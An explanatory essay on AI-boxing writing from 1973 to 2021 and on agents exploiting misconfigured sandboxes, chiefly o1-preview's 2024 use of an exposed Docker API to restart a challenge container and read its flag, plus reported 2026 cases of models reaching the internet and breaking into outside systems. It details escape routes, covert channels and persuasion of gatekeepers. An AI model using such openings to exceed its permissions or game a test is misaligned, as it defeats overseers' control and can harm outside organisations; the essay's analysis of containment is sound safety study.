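# AI boxing literature and agents that exploit misconfigured sandboxes

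## What an AI box and a sandbox are, and how a forecast can be compared with an event

An AI box is an arrangement, imagined or real, that cuts an artificial intelligence system off from the world except for a few controlled channels. In the simplest version, the system runs on a computer with no network connection and exchanges typed messages with one person, the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. People could then question or study a machine they do not yet trust. However, the machine might persuade the gatekeeper to release it, break the software that holds it, or send information out through a covert channel, a path not built for communication, such as the faint radio signals from a working circuit.

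Two older sets of writing are relevant to this worry. From the 1970s on, computer scientists, and later philosophers, wrote about confining first ordinary programs and then intelligent machines. Separately, researchers who trained programs on games and simulators described systems that earned high scores by exploiting flaws in those environments.

The events came later. In 2024 a language model in a hacking exercise run by OpenAI got its answer through an administration interface that a wrong setting had left exposed. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, models at the company got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during tests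 and entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later added a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first search had missed.

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) define containment as keeping a system inside set limits and keeping researchers' observations of it trustworthy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's.) They did not think an air gap, or physical disconnection from the network, was enough. It removes some channels, but the system could still tamper with the test data or hardware. They therefore also asked for tripwires, automatic checks that halt a system or alert its developers when it crosses a limit. They also saw a circular problem, because researchers learn what a system can do and what it aims at mainly by testing it, so they have to run the test before they know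 whether the test is safe.

### The sandbox as working software

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a program or an agent runs. In its glossary entry *Sandbox*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an environment that lets potentially malicious software access only the system resources it has permission to use. One of NIST's examples is the Java applet, a small program that a web page loaded into the visitor's browser. AI agents need similar restrictions. An agent is a language model that works through tools over many steps, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing another. Its testers cannot easily predict which tools it will need.

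Modern practice differs from the older picture of a mind in a box. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a set-up in which the model runs outside the sandbox and a testing program called Inspect, also outside, passes the model's commands in. An agent of this kind escapes when its commands affect something beyond the sandbox, even if it doesn't copy itself anywhere.

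A typical sandbox has several layers. The lowest is the host machine, the computer whose processor and memory the sandbox uses. A virtual machine is a simulated computer on that host with its own operating system, and the virtualisation software limits how far that system controls the real hardware. A container is lighter. It gives each application its own view of the operating system, so that the application can see and affect only itself (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*). The container has its own files but relies on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, for everything else, so a flaw in that shared kernel can expose every container on the machine. For high-risk tests, the UK AI Security Institute offers full virtual machines instead.

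These layers are often nested. Testers may run containers inside a virtual machine, which is then the containers' "host", as in the 2024 exercise. An agent that reaches the host has therefore not necessarily reached a physical computer.

The network boundary determines which other machines a program in the sandbox can contact, and it is separate from the boundary of the container. Docker, which makes the best-known tool for running containers, compares the containers on one host to physical machines plugged into a common switch. Depending on the settings, they can exchange traffic with one another and with computers elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute classifies isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the protection of the host, and the model's reach over the network. A sandbox can hold on one axis and fail on another, so an agent that reaches the internet through a gap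 in the network settings can reasonably be said to have escaped, even though its container is intact.

Administrators start, stop and inspect containers through an administration interface. In Docker, this is the Docker API (application programming interface), which other programs use to send commands to a background program called the daemon. The daemon normally has full administrator rights over the host. Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should control it, because it can give a container unrestricted access to the host's files. By default, only users on the host with the right permissions can reach the interface. Administrators can open it to a network, but the documentation warns that a firewall that keeps other machines out may still let in containers on the host, including any used as sandboxes. Current versions of Docker will not start if an administrator exposes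 the interface without encryption.

### Three kinds of opening

An opening is anything that lets a program out. Suppose a school keeps the answers to an exam in a locked cabinet in the exam room. A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves open what somebody meant to close, as when the caretaker forgets to turn the key in a working lock. A known vulnerability is a defect that the maker has already announced. For example, the caretaker turns the key, but the lock springs open if someone knocks it in the right place, and the school has not fitted the replacement that the maker offers. A zero-day is a defect that the maker has not yet heard of, so no replacement exists and even a careful school would have bought the lock.

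NIST's glossary defines *vulnerability* more loosely, as any exploitable weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls. According to the entry *misconfiguration*, NIST generally counts configuration problems as vulnerabilities, though one of its validation programmes reserves the word for software flaws. That narrower meaning is more useful for sandbox escapes because the remedies differ. An administrator can correct a setting in minutes and can close a known vulnerability by installing the fix. Against what NIST calls a *zero day attack*, there is no fix to install, so a second layer of defence has to hold. The distinction also matters when judging the agent, because finding a misconfiguration by trying what is open shows persistence, while working out an unknown software flaw shows skill.

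There are real examples of each kind. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the internet access in its three July cases to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. On known flaws, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) reports that a search of the public database of software flaws found critical vulnerabilities, discovered within the previous two years, in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product examined. Each such flaw is a zero-day if someone else finds it before the maker does, and once it is known, it can still be exploited on any machine without the fix.

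An agent can also do harm outside its sandbox without exploiting a flaw in it. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model exceeded its permissions, but it did not break out, because its testers had deliberately connected it to the internet.

### Hacking exercises as tests

The 2024 episode and the three that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 all arose in capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs. The organisers of a CTF hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the player has to break in and read it. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the safety report on two language models from 2024, describes a typical web challenge in which the flag is on a virtual machine running faulty software that the player must exploit over the network. Other challenges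 involve weak encryption or a program that the player has to take apart and analyse.

Laboratories run these contests on models to estimate how much a model could contribute to a real attack. The format suits automatic testing because a flag is either right or wrong and the challenges are graded by difficulty. OpenAI used more than a hundred challenges, from high-school to professional level, and allowed 12 attempts at each, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The model o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 2.5% of the professional ones, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. Two years later, the models under test could break into real companies. The volume of testing had also grown, and Anthropic's search in July 2026 covered 141,006 evaluation runs. Fortune describes a run as one test session in which a model works on a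 task in a controlled environment while the testers log its actions.

A CTF puts unusual strain on a sandbox. The flag proves only that the player obtained the text, not how. OpenAI noted that most of the solutions its two models found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A hacking contest encourages this because the player is supposed to break into some places where it has no permission to be, but not others.

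Testers also want to measure a model's full ability, so OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their 2026 tests with certain safeguards switched off. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), a paper on testing agents, distinguishes inner protections, which constrain the agent's own behaviour, from outer protections, which are features of the test environment. With safeguards off, containment depends more on the outer protections. The paper concludes that the environment must be more secure than the target. If the target is carefully checked cryptographic software and the sandbox is an average Linux system, the agent may find it easier to escape the sandbox than to solve the challenge.

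### The five links of an escape

The claim that somebody foresaw an escape is vague unless we specify which part they foresaw. An escape has five parts: motive, opening, knowledge of the boundary, use of the access, and detection. In the exam room example, a pupil whose question paper is blank faces a blocked task, which nobody can complete as intended because something needed is missing.

The motive is the pupil's reason for looking for another way, which might be a grudge against the school, a habit of trying doors, or just the wish to hand something in. The opening is the unlocked cabinet. Knowledge of the boundary is whether the pupil, when reaching for the handle, knew the cabinet was off limits or thought it was part of the exam. Use made of the access could range from copying one answer to changing the whole class's marks. Detection covers who noticed and when, whether that was the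 invigilator on the spot, a colleague weeks later, or nobody.

The links are worth separating because they vary independently. A model with a harmless motive can find a spectacular opening, and even a trivial opening can lead to serious damage. The links also require different evidence. Investigators establish the opening from the configuration of the machines and the use from logs. For motive and knowledge they depend largely on what the model wrote while it worked, which is weaker evidence. They establish detection mostly by comparing dates. Anthropic's fourth case took place in January 2026, but the company did not identify the transcripts that contained it until August.

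### Four grades of forecast

Forecasts of escape differ in how much they commit their authors to. The table gives four grades, with an invented sentence for each.

| Grade | What the forecast states | Invented sentence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escape is possible | "A clever enough program could get out of any computer that holds it." | No run of uneventful tests, however long |
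| 2 | Escape is likely under stated conditions | "An agent that has network tools and a task it cannot finish will leave its sandbox more often than not." | A series of such tests in which most agents stayed inside |
| 3 | Escape by a stated kind of route | "Agents will get out through settings that administrators left open." | Escapes that turn out to run through unknown software flaws |
| 4 | Escape by this route for this reason | "An agent whose target machine is down will look for another way to the flag and will fetch it through an open administration interface." | An agent that used the same interface for another purpose, such as copying itself |

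The sentence about the clever program gets the lowest grade because it gives no conditions, odds or route, so any escape would seem to confirm it. The sentence about network tools is better because a tester could set up those conditions and count the escapes, but it doesn't specify the way out. The sentence about settings does specify a kind of opening, and it would be wrong if agents relied on zero-days instead. Only the last sentence gives both an opening and a motive.

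A little probability shows why specific forecasts deserve more credit when they come true. Write E for an escape, R for a particular route and M for a particular motive. Then

P(E and R and M) ≤ P(E and R) ≤ P(E),

because each added detail can only remove cases. An author who names both route and motive has more ways of being wrong.

A forecast's wording matters as much as its detail. "Agents could get out through an open interface" names a route but claims only that it is possible. A list of thirty possible routes commits its author to very little, so it deserves less credit than a text that singles out one route and gives reasons to expect it.

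The scale also omits parts of an episode. Grade 3 covers the opening and grade 4 covers the motive, but no grade covers what the agent believed about the boundary, what it did with the access, or whether anyone noticed. An author might describe the open interface exactly but expect a machine that wants freedom to use it while its keepers watch closely. If the agent only wanted its flag and nobody was watching, the forecast gets grade 3 for the route but is wrong about the motive and the detection.

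## The 2024 hacking exercise in which o1-preview used an exposed Docker interface

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model's system card (OpenAI, 2024) briefly describes one attempt at a capture-the-flag challenge that did not go as the testers had planned.

### The run

The challenge required the model to find and exploit a flaw in software running in a container that it had to reach over a network. A bug in OpenAI's testing infrastructure kept that container from starting, so the model's attempts to connect failed. The model suspected a fault in DNS, the service that translates machine names into network addresses, and scanned the network with a standard mapping tool. The scan found the Docker API of the evaluation host, the virtual machine that ran the challenge containers, because a misconfiguration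 had left the API accessible to the model.

The model used this interface to list the containers on the host and identify the broken one. It briefly tried to work out why the container had failed to start, but could not fix it. It then started a new instance of the same container with a different start command that printed the file holding the flag. Docker logs what a container prints, and the model read the flag from the log through the interface.

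The run depended on two separate faults, the bug that stopped the target and the setting that exposed the Docker interface. OpenAI had chosen challenges partly for having working task environments, so it had not meant to test how the model would handle a target that was down. The exercise was meant to measure skill at exploiting vulnerabilities, but the model got the flag without exploiting one, using only the interface's ordinary functions.

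OpenAI added that its infrastructure had remained secure and did not rely on container-host isolation or the virtual machine boundary for security. The company had therefore accounted for the possibility that an agent could take over the machine running the challenges. It did not describe the protection it relied on, so outsiders cannot judge how much safety margin was left.

The run used the "pre-mitigation" version of o1-preview, which OpenAI kept for research. Its post-training differed from the public version's, and it lacked the additional safety training. It is unclear whether the public version would have done the same. Much of the safety work in the card concerns refusing harmful requests, and restarting a broken container does not look like one.

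OpenAI presented the run as one noteworthy example of reward hacking. It wrote that better reasoning had made such behaviour more common, both in loosely specified tasks and in tasks that bugs should have made impossible, but it published no rate. One full round of testing involved more than 1,200 attempts per model (over a hundred challenges with 12 attempts each), and OpenAI tested its models throughout their development. A single example cannot show whether the run was a rare event among thousands or what the model usually did when a target was down and an interface was open.

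### How good a hacker it was

The scores given earlier for o1-preview, such as 2.5% of the professional challenges, came from a near-final version with safety training. The final version did better, and OpenAI wrote that it roughly matched the pre-mitigation model. The final version's scores are therefore the best indication of how capable the model in the run was. OpenAI (2024) measured o1-preview again with an updated method in a second system card, published in December 2024 for the full o1 model. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved at least once in 12 attempts.

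| Model and date of the card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, near-final (September) | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final (September) | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-mini, a smaller model (September) | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, measured again (December) | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 (December) | 46% | 13% | 13% |

Allowing 12 attempts makes a weak model look stronger. A model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge on any one attempt has about a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts. The scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. OpenAI described the differences between its two sets of results as slight, but o1-preview went from solving none of the collegiate challenges to solving a quarter of them.

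Even the successes were often less impressive than they sound, since most of them were unforeseen shortcuts. In one example, from a footnote to OpenAI's September card, the model used a simple Python technique to solve a challenge that was supposed to require an advanced one. This was an easier way to solve the challenge as set, whereas in the run with the broken container the model bypassed the challenge altogether.

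According to OpenAI, the models also sometimes carried out good ideas badly or failed to change strategy when their first one failed. METR, a research non-profit that tested the models before release, found that they seemed to struggle to use tools and respond properly to feedback when run with basic supporting software.

The run with the broken container is therefore poor evidence of hacking skill. It required persistence and a working knowledge of common administration tools. But this also means that a low score on hacking challenges did little to rule out such an episode. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low because it could not exploit real software well enough, and that test did not measure how the model would behave when it found an exposed interface.

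### Benign behaviour and power seeking

OpenAI called the model's behaviour "benign and within the range of systems administration and troubleshooting tasks" that it expects models to perform. But it also wrote that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and then used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

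The verdicts are compatible because "benign" refers to the goal and consequences in this case, while "power seeking" refers to a pattern of action that could serve a harmful goal equally well. Suppose an office worker cannot open a file, finds the server room unlocked and copies the file from the server. The manager may decide that the worker did no harm, since the worker needed the file and touched nothing else. The manager may also conclude that this worker will go into the server room when a task stalls, which would matter more if the room held the payroll.

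There would be a conflict only if "power seeking" meant wanting power for its own sake, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model did. It gained control over the containers on the host and, as far as OpenAI reported, used that control only to examine the target and get the flag. The run is also weak evidence for instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give reasons for the same subgoals, because it is a single instance of the predicted pattern and involved only one goal.

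The hacking run still carries some weight because the obstacle and the opening were both accidents. The September card also covers tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Apollo strongly nudged o1-preview to pursue a goal and then let it find a file showing that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes pretended to share the developers' aims. Critics can argue that a model in such a test is acting out a script, but this is harder to argue about the hacking run, which nobody had arranged.

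### Was it an escape?

The popular coverage was more dramatic than OpenAI's account. ZME Science wrote that the system had shown an unexpected ability to "break out of its virtual machine environment", and an OpenAI researcher said on social media that the model had broken out of its host virtual machine. Both claims conflict with OpenAI's published account, in which the host that the model reached was itself a virtual machine. Nothing in that account suggests that the model got from there to the physical computer or the internet.

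There is a better case for saying that the model escaped from the containers. MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques that security teams use, describes an adversary who breaks out of a container or virtualised environment to gain access to the underlying host. The model did gain access to the host's controls, and OpenAI wrote of "access to the Docker host". But the model broke nothing to get there, since it only sent requests over the network to an interface that answered them. Whether this was an escape depends on whether the word requires defeating a barrier or only reaching what the barrier should have protected.

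The disagreement is also about which boundary counts as the sandbox. OpenAI could say that its infrastructure had remained secure because it meant the whole installation, including outer protection that it did not describe. But if the sandbox is the set of containers that the testers intended the model to use, the model escaped it. The model is probably best described as having used an exposed Docker interface to get from the container network to the containers' host, without getting past the outer protection. In the 2026 incident, by contrast, OpenAI reported that its agents left their sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability.

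The model tried the intended path and found it closed before it launched a modified program. When it gained control of the containers, it first tried to repair the target, which an agent that only wanted to cheat would have had little reason to do. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* treats the run as cheating and leaves out this order of events. It describes the run under a heading about o1 trying to trick the evaluation system, and says the model launched a modified program instead of following the intended path. The attempted repair counts against the idea that the model set out to fool anyone, though it does not prove that the model thought its eventual solution was legitimate.

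### The later model

In the December card, OpenAI wrote that with o1 it had not observed the reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks that it had seen with o1-preview. It would be easy to read this as an improvement in the model. But a run like the one in September needs several things to coincide:

P(such a run) = P(target down) × P(interface open, given that the target is down) × P(model uses the interface, given both).

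Only the last factor describes the model. If OpenAI's engineers had fixed the bug or closed the interface by December, the behaviour would have disappeared even if the model's tendencies had stayed the same. OpenAI mentioned an updated evaluation method but did not say whether either fault was still present. The statement would be more convincing if OpenAI had deliberately broken the target, left the interface open and found that o1 did not use it.

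It is also unclear how well the tests represent the released product. The blogger thezvi argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the data in the December card did not reflect the model OpenAI had released. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had tested a near-final version. This matters because September's near-final and final versions of o1-preview had scored quite differently on the same hacking challenges.

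### The five links in this run

| Link | What is known about the run | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The model was trying to get the flag after the intended route had failed | Fairly good, because the sequence of actions fits, including the attempted repair |
| Opening | A misconfiguration exposed the Docker API to the container network | Strong, because OpenAI ran the machines and could inspect their settings |
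| Knowledge of the boundary | Unknown | OpenAI published none of the model's reasoning on this point |
| Use made of the access | The model listed containers, tried a repair, started one altered copy and read one flag | Good, although OpenAI published a summary and not the full log |
| Detection | Someone at OpenAI knew of the run by 12 September 2024, the date of the card | Weak on how and when, because OpenAI gave no timeline |

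It is hard to tell whether the model knew it was acting outside the exercise. Organisers of hacking contests often hide the way in behind an unexpected service, so a player who finds an open interface may reasonably take it for part of the puzzle. But the model had worked out that the target was broken and that the interface controlled the host machine, which should have hinted that it had left the puzzle. OpenAI's account does not include the model's instructions, so readers cannot tell whether those instructions ruled out using the interface.

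OpenAI disclosed little about how it detected the exploit. The flag was genuine, so a program that checked only the flag would have recorded a solved challenge. Someone had to examine the model's steps to learn how it had obtained the flag. OpenAI did not mention any alarm that went off when the model reached the interface, or say how long its staff took to find the run. The Decoder reported that the company had put additional safeguards in place, but OpenAI mentioned none in its own account of the run.

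## Escape by persuasion and hidden channels in the writing of 1973 to 2021

The older literature on confinement describes two escape routes most fully, persuading people and leaking information through hidden channels. In OpenAI's account of the 2024 run, the model had nobody to persuade and no information to leak. A three-page note about a problem in commercial computing first described hidden channels, before the literature turned to persuasion.

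### Lampson's leaking program

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs a program that belongs to somebody else. For example, a company might enter its payroll into an outside firm's tax program. The company wants the results but does not want the program to pass the salaries to the firm. Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. The program does not need to be intelligent, because its owner plans the leak.

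Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as saving the data to a file that the owner can open later. Others are harder to spot. The tax program can encode information in the bill for its use, since the owner must get a copy. It can also send data through file locks on systems that stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. It opens a certain file to send a one and leaves it closed to send a zero, and a second program run by the owner reads each bit by checking whether the file is locked. Two more files serve as clocks, so that each side can tell when the next bit is ready.

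Lampson's example of a covert channel was the load on the system. The confined program varies how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk, and another program on the same machine detects the changes in performance. The signal is noisy, but if the program has any effect on performance, however small, suitable coding can get the information through reliably. Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance what the program puts into the bill and the load. The operating system would enforce the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. If enforcement took too many resources, the customer could accept some leakage and limit the amount.

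Lampson set ordinary access control aside at the start because he thought designers already knew how to do it well enough. The exposed Docker interface of 2024 was a failure of ordinary access control, but two of his remarks still apply to it. He proposed that any program a confined program calls must either be confined too or be trusted not to help it leak data. Docker's background program was not confined, and it was not safe for the model to reach. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. An interface that someone forgot to close illustrates this difficulty, although he was worried about data getting out and the model in 2024 gained control of machines.

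### Vinge's locked house

Twenty years later, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered the confinement of superhuman machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He was responding to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine such machines physically or bind them with built-in rules, then examine their output and use it safely. Vinge thought that confinement could not work in practice. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house and able to exchange only limited data with masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that, over some years of its own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

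If the prisoner in the house thinks a million times faster than the master, the prisoner has nearly two years to prepare the next message while the master spends one minute reading the last. In a week of the master's time, the prisoner has about 19,000 years.

Speed may not be enough, however. Vinge himself asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living, and he thought a truly superhuman mind would be more than a fast human one. The house argument therefore works only if the prisoner is already about as clever as a person and the masters act on its advice. They could ignore all advice, but then they would get nothing from the machine. Vinge did not discuss whether the confinement was secure, because he wanted to show that the prisoner could get out even if it was.

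### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, devised a game to test whether a person could always refuse to let an AI out of its box. His web page of rules opens with a sceptic who asks why people cannot keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The reply is that an AI well beyond human intelligence would convince them to let it out, however much security they put on the box, because humans are not secure. The sceptic answers that a person can always just say no.

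One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. They talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum if the gatekeeper does not let the AI out. The AI player may lie and manipulate within the story but may not offer the other player anything real, such as money. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including dropping out of character, but must keep talking. A release counts only if the gatekeeper chooses it voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words does not count. The AI player also decides the result of any test inside the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can produce one, and the gatekeeper cannot claim that it killed the patients.

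Yudkowsky won two games as the AI in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20. The only agreed rules for these games were secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and he wrote the full protocol afterwards. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked what losing did to him.

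Three wins in five games show that some gatekeepers give in, but they are little evidence of how often. Even if the five games were a fair sample, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample was not fair, because the same person played the AI each time, and he judged that his last three opponents were curious rather than sincerely convinced that they could hold out.

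The players' conversations remain secret because the rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky's reason was that sceptics who read a transcript would say that they would have acted differently. He hinted only that he had used no clever trick and had done it "the hard way". The secrecy makes the game harder to dismiss, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether the winning arguments would work on a guard responsible for containing a real machine. The page calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

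Other people have repeated the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, so only one of the two was an escape. Tuxedage also found the original rules lacking and wrote an altered set, which makes later results harder to compare with Yudkowsky's. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of releasing the AI. In the title of an earlier forum post, from January 2013, the poster reports trying the experiment and losing. These players volunteered and chose to write about their games, so counting their posts would not give a reliable escape rate.

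Yudkowsky considered lax security in his rules for the AI-box experiment. He acknowledged that a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone. He also described a gatekeeper who grants a connection meant only for receiving information. If that connection can send arbitrary web requests, a real AI could obviously use it to escape. Neither escape counts as a win, because the gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily. The second example closely resembles the misconfigured network boundaries of later years, since someone believes a connection is more limited than it is. But Yudkowsky's gatekeeper grants the connection during a conversation, whereas in 2024 the opening existed before the model sent its first command.

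### From a leakproof world to a one-bit answer

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers asked how far better confinement could reduce the risk. He proposed creating AI inside a simulated world, where it could act freely without affecting people. Its makers would watch how it behaved before deciding whether to give it access to the real world. He called the ideal a "leakproof singularity", where "singularity" means a runaway growth of machine intelligence. The laws of a leakproof simulation would allow no action that leads outside it. Chalmers called such an action a "red pill", after the pill in *The Matrix* that takes people out of a simulated world.

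Chalmers concluded that perfect containment was unattainable. An AI that people cannot observe is useless to them, but observing it lets out information that affects them. A superintelligent system with some knowledge of human psychology could behave in ways that led its observers to release it, even if they never spoke to it. Chalmers therefore also wanted to keep information from leaking in. He held that the makers should not talk to the system or give it information about people, and that they should leave as few quirks in the simulation as possible, since the system might use them to work out an exit. He still thought the method worthwhile for early systems, which he expected people could observe safely, at least initially.

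An exposed administration interface is a red pill in Chalmers's sense, because it lets a system inside the environment take actions that have effects outside it. Chalmers thought that designers could in principle leave red pills out, and that the observers were the harder problem. The 2024 run fits poorly with this view, because the system was an early and fairly weak one, of the sort he was most hopeful about, and it reached the host through a mistake in the design of its environment. Developers had also abandoned his other precaution long before, by training language models on enormous quantities of human writing.

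Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to define Chalmers's problem formally. He proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment, which he said might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from its work. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, cite his advice to let the AI answer only yes or no, which leaves it little room for manipulation, and never to let it out of the box.

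The first of these resembles Lampson's idea of limiting how much can leak. One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and *n* answers can form at most 2^*n* different messages, so twenty answers allow up to 1,048,576. A narrow channel therefore slows a manipulator but does not stop one who has time and a keeper who continues to ask questions. It also makes the system much less useful. Restricting an agent to yes-or-no answers would have prevented it from scanning a network, but also from taking part in the hacking exercise.

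In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered a less restricted system, the oracle, which is a boxed AI that only answers questions. Even if the box is perfect, the answers still affect the world. The oracle might manipulate its controllers socially, pretend to be benevolent, or try blackmail or bribery. It might also give advice that people follow for good reasons but that has the side effect of releasing it, as in the route Vinge described. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described their review of possible controls as generally discouraging. They recommended physical controls in every case but did not think them sufficient.

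Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Alfonseca and colleagues summarise it, he separated capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which tries to give it acceptable goals. He listed four methods of capability control:

- boxing, which contains the system physically or restricts the information that passes in and out
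- incentives, which make the system depend on a reward that people control
- stunting, which means running it on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data
- tripwires, here meaning automatic shutdown.

Bostrom argued that boxing could not guarantee safety if it allowed even minimal communication. He also thought incentives were weak because a superintelligence might not trust people to deliver the promised reward. In the 2024 run, the more mundane problem was that the people in charge did not fully control access to the reward. The run also gives little reason to rely on stunting, because o1-preview found the interface despite being a poor hacker by professional standards, though nobody had stunted it on purpose.

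By the end of the period, some authors expected less of boxing. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) called confinement a low-quality solution on its own but argued that, as an additional measure, it could stop some treacherous AIs, meaning systems that behave well until they can get away with behaving badly. He combined known boxing ideas into a multilevel model based on nuclear safety engineering, which assumes that individual barriers will sometimes fail. This is closer to OpenAI's position in 2024, since the company had not counted on the containers to hold.

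### The halting-problem argument

Alfonseca and colleagues went further than the earlier authors and argued that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, whether or not its guards are gullible. The argument had already appeared in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the same paper.

It starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Watching a program for longer does not settle the question in general, because a program that has looped for a million steps may stop on the next.

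Alfonseca and colleagues then define a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which takes a program *R* and its input *D* and answers correctly whether running them will harm people. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. They show in four steps that nobody can write the first function:

1. Suppose that Harm works for every program and every input.
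2. Take any program *T* with input *I*, and build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* finishes. Asking Harm about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* finishes.
4. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

To apply this result to AI, the paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. Judging the superintelligence would then mean judging every program it might run. Since Control depends on Harm, the paper concludes that the containment problem has no general solution.

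The proof is sound, but it applies only to a judge that never errs. A Control function that blocked every program would never let a harmful one through, and it fails the definition only because it would also block harmless ones. The 2021 version acknowledges that engineers deal with other unsolvable problems by accepting approximate answers, and that the best case here is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. It also changes a section heading from "Containment is incomputable" to "Total containment is incomputable". The result therefore leaves room for a judge that errs on the side of blocking.

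*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, argued that a limit on predicting all programs does not rule out predicting a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and engineers have formally verified an operating system. The response added that designers could in principle build a capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine useful against epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. CSER agreed that complex systems may be very hard to predict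 in practice, but denied that computability theory makes the task hopeless.

Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right about superintelligence, their theorem has little to do with one badly configured host. Whether a container can reach its host's Docker interface depends on a finite list of settings on that machine. An administrator can find out by trying to connect, without knowing the program's goals or whether it will ever finish.

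Lampson pointed out that confinement is a constraint people impose on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. A box can therefore hold a program even if nobody can predict what the program would do outside it. Alfonseca and colleagues were asking a different question, which is when it is safe to let a program out. Their proof presupposes a working box, because step 3 depends on *T* being unable to harm anyone while it runs, and they justify this by saying that it is isolated from the outside world. Despite its title, the paper gives no reason to think that isolation itself must fail.

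### Why persuasion dominated, and how well the texts fit

Several of these writers were answering the objection that people could simply keep a dangerous AI locked up. Vinge was replying to Drexler, and Yudkowsky to acquaintances who kept suggesting sealed hardware. To make their answers convincing, they accepted the objection's assumptions, granting good hardware and a single narrow channel, and looked for what could still go wrong. The remaining weakness was the person at the other end of the channel. They also assumed that the AI was far cleverer than its guards, which made it plausible that this person would give in.

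Persuasion was therefore prominent because of how the argument was set up, not because anyone had compared the possible routes and found it the most likely. The essay on the later games even says that a superintelligence would persuade its keepers unless it did something more creative. The table compares what the main texts rely on with the 2024 run.

| Text | What the escape or the argument depends on | Whether the 2024 run involved it |
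|---|---|---|
| Lampson | An accomplice outside who collects the leaked data | No, the model fetched the flag for its own task |
| Vinge | A very fast thinker whose masters act on its advice | No, the model sent requests to software |
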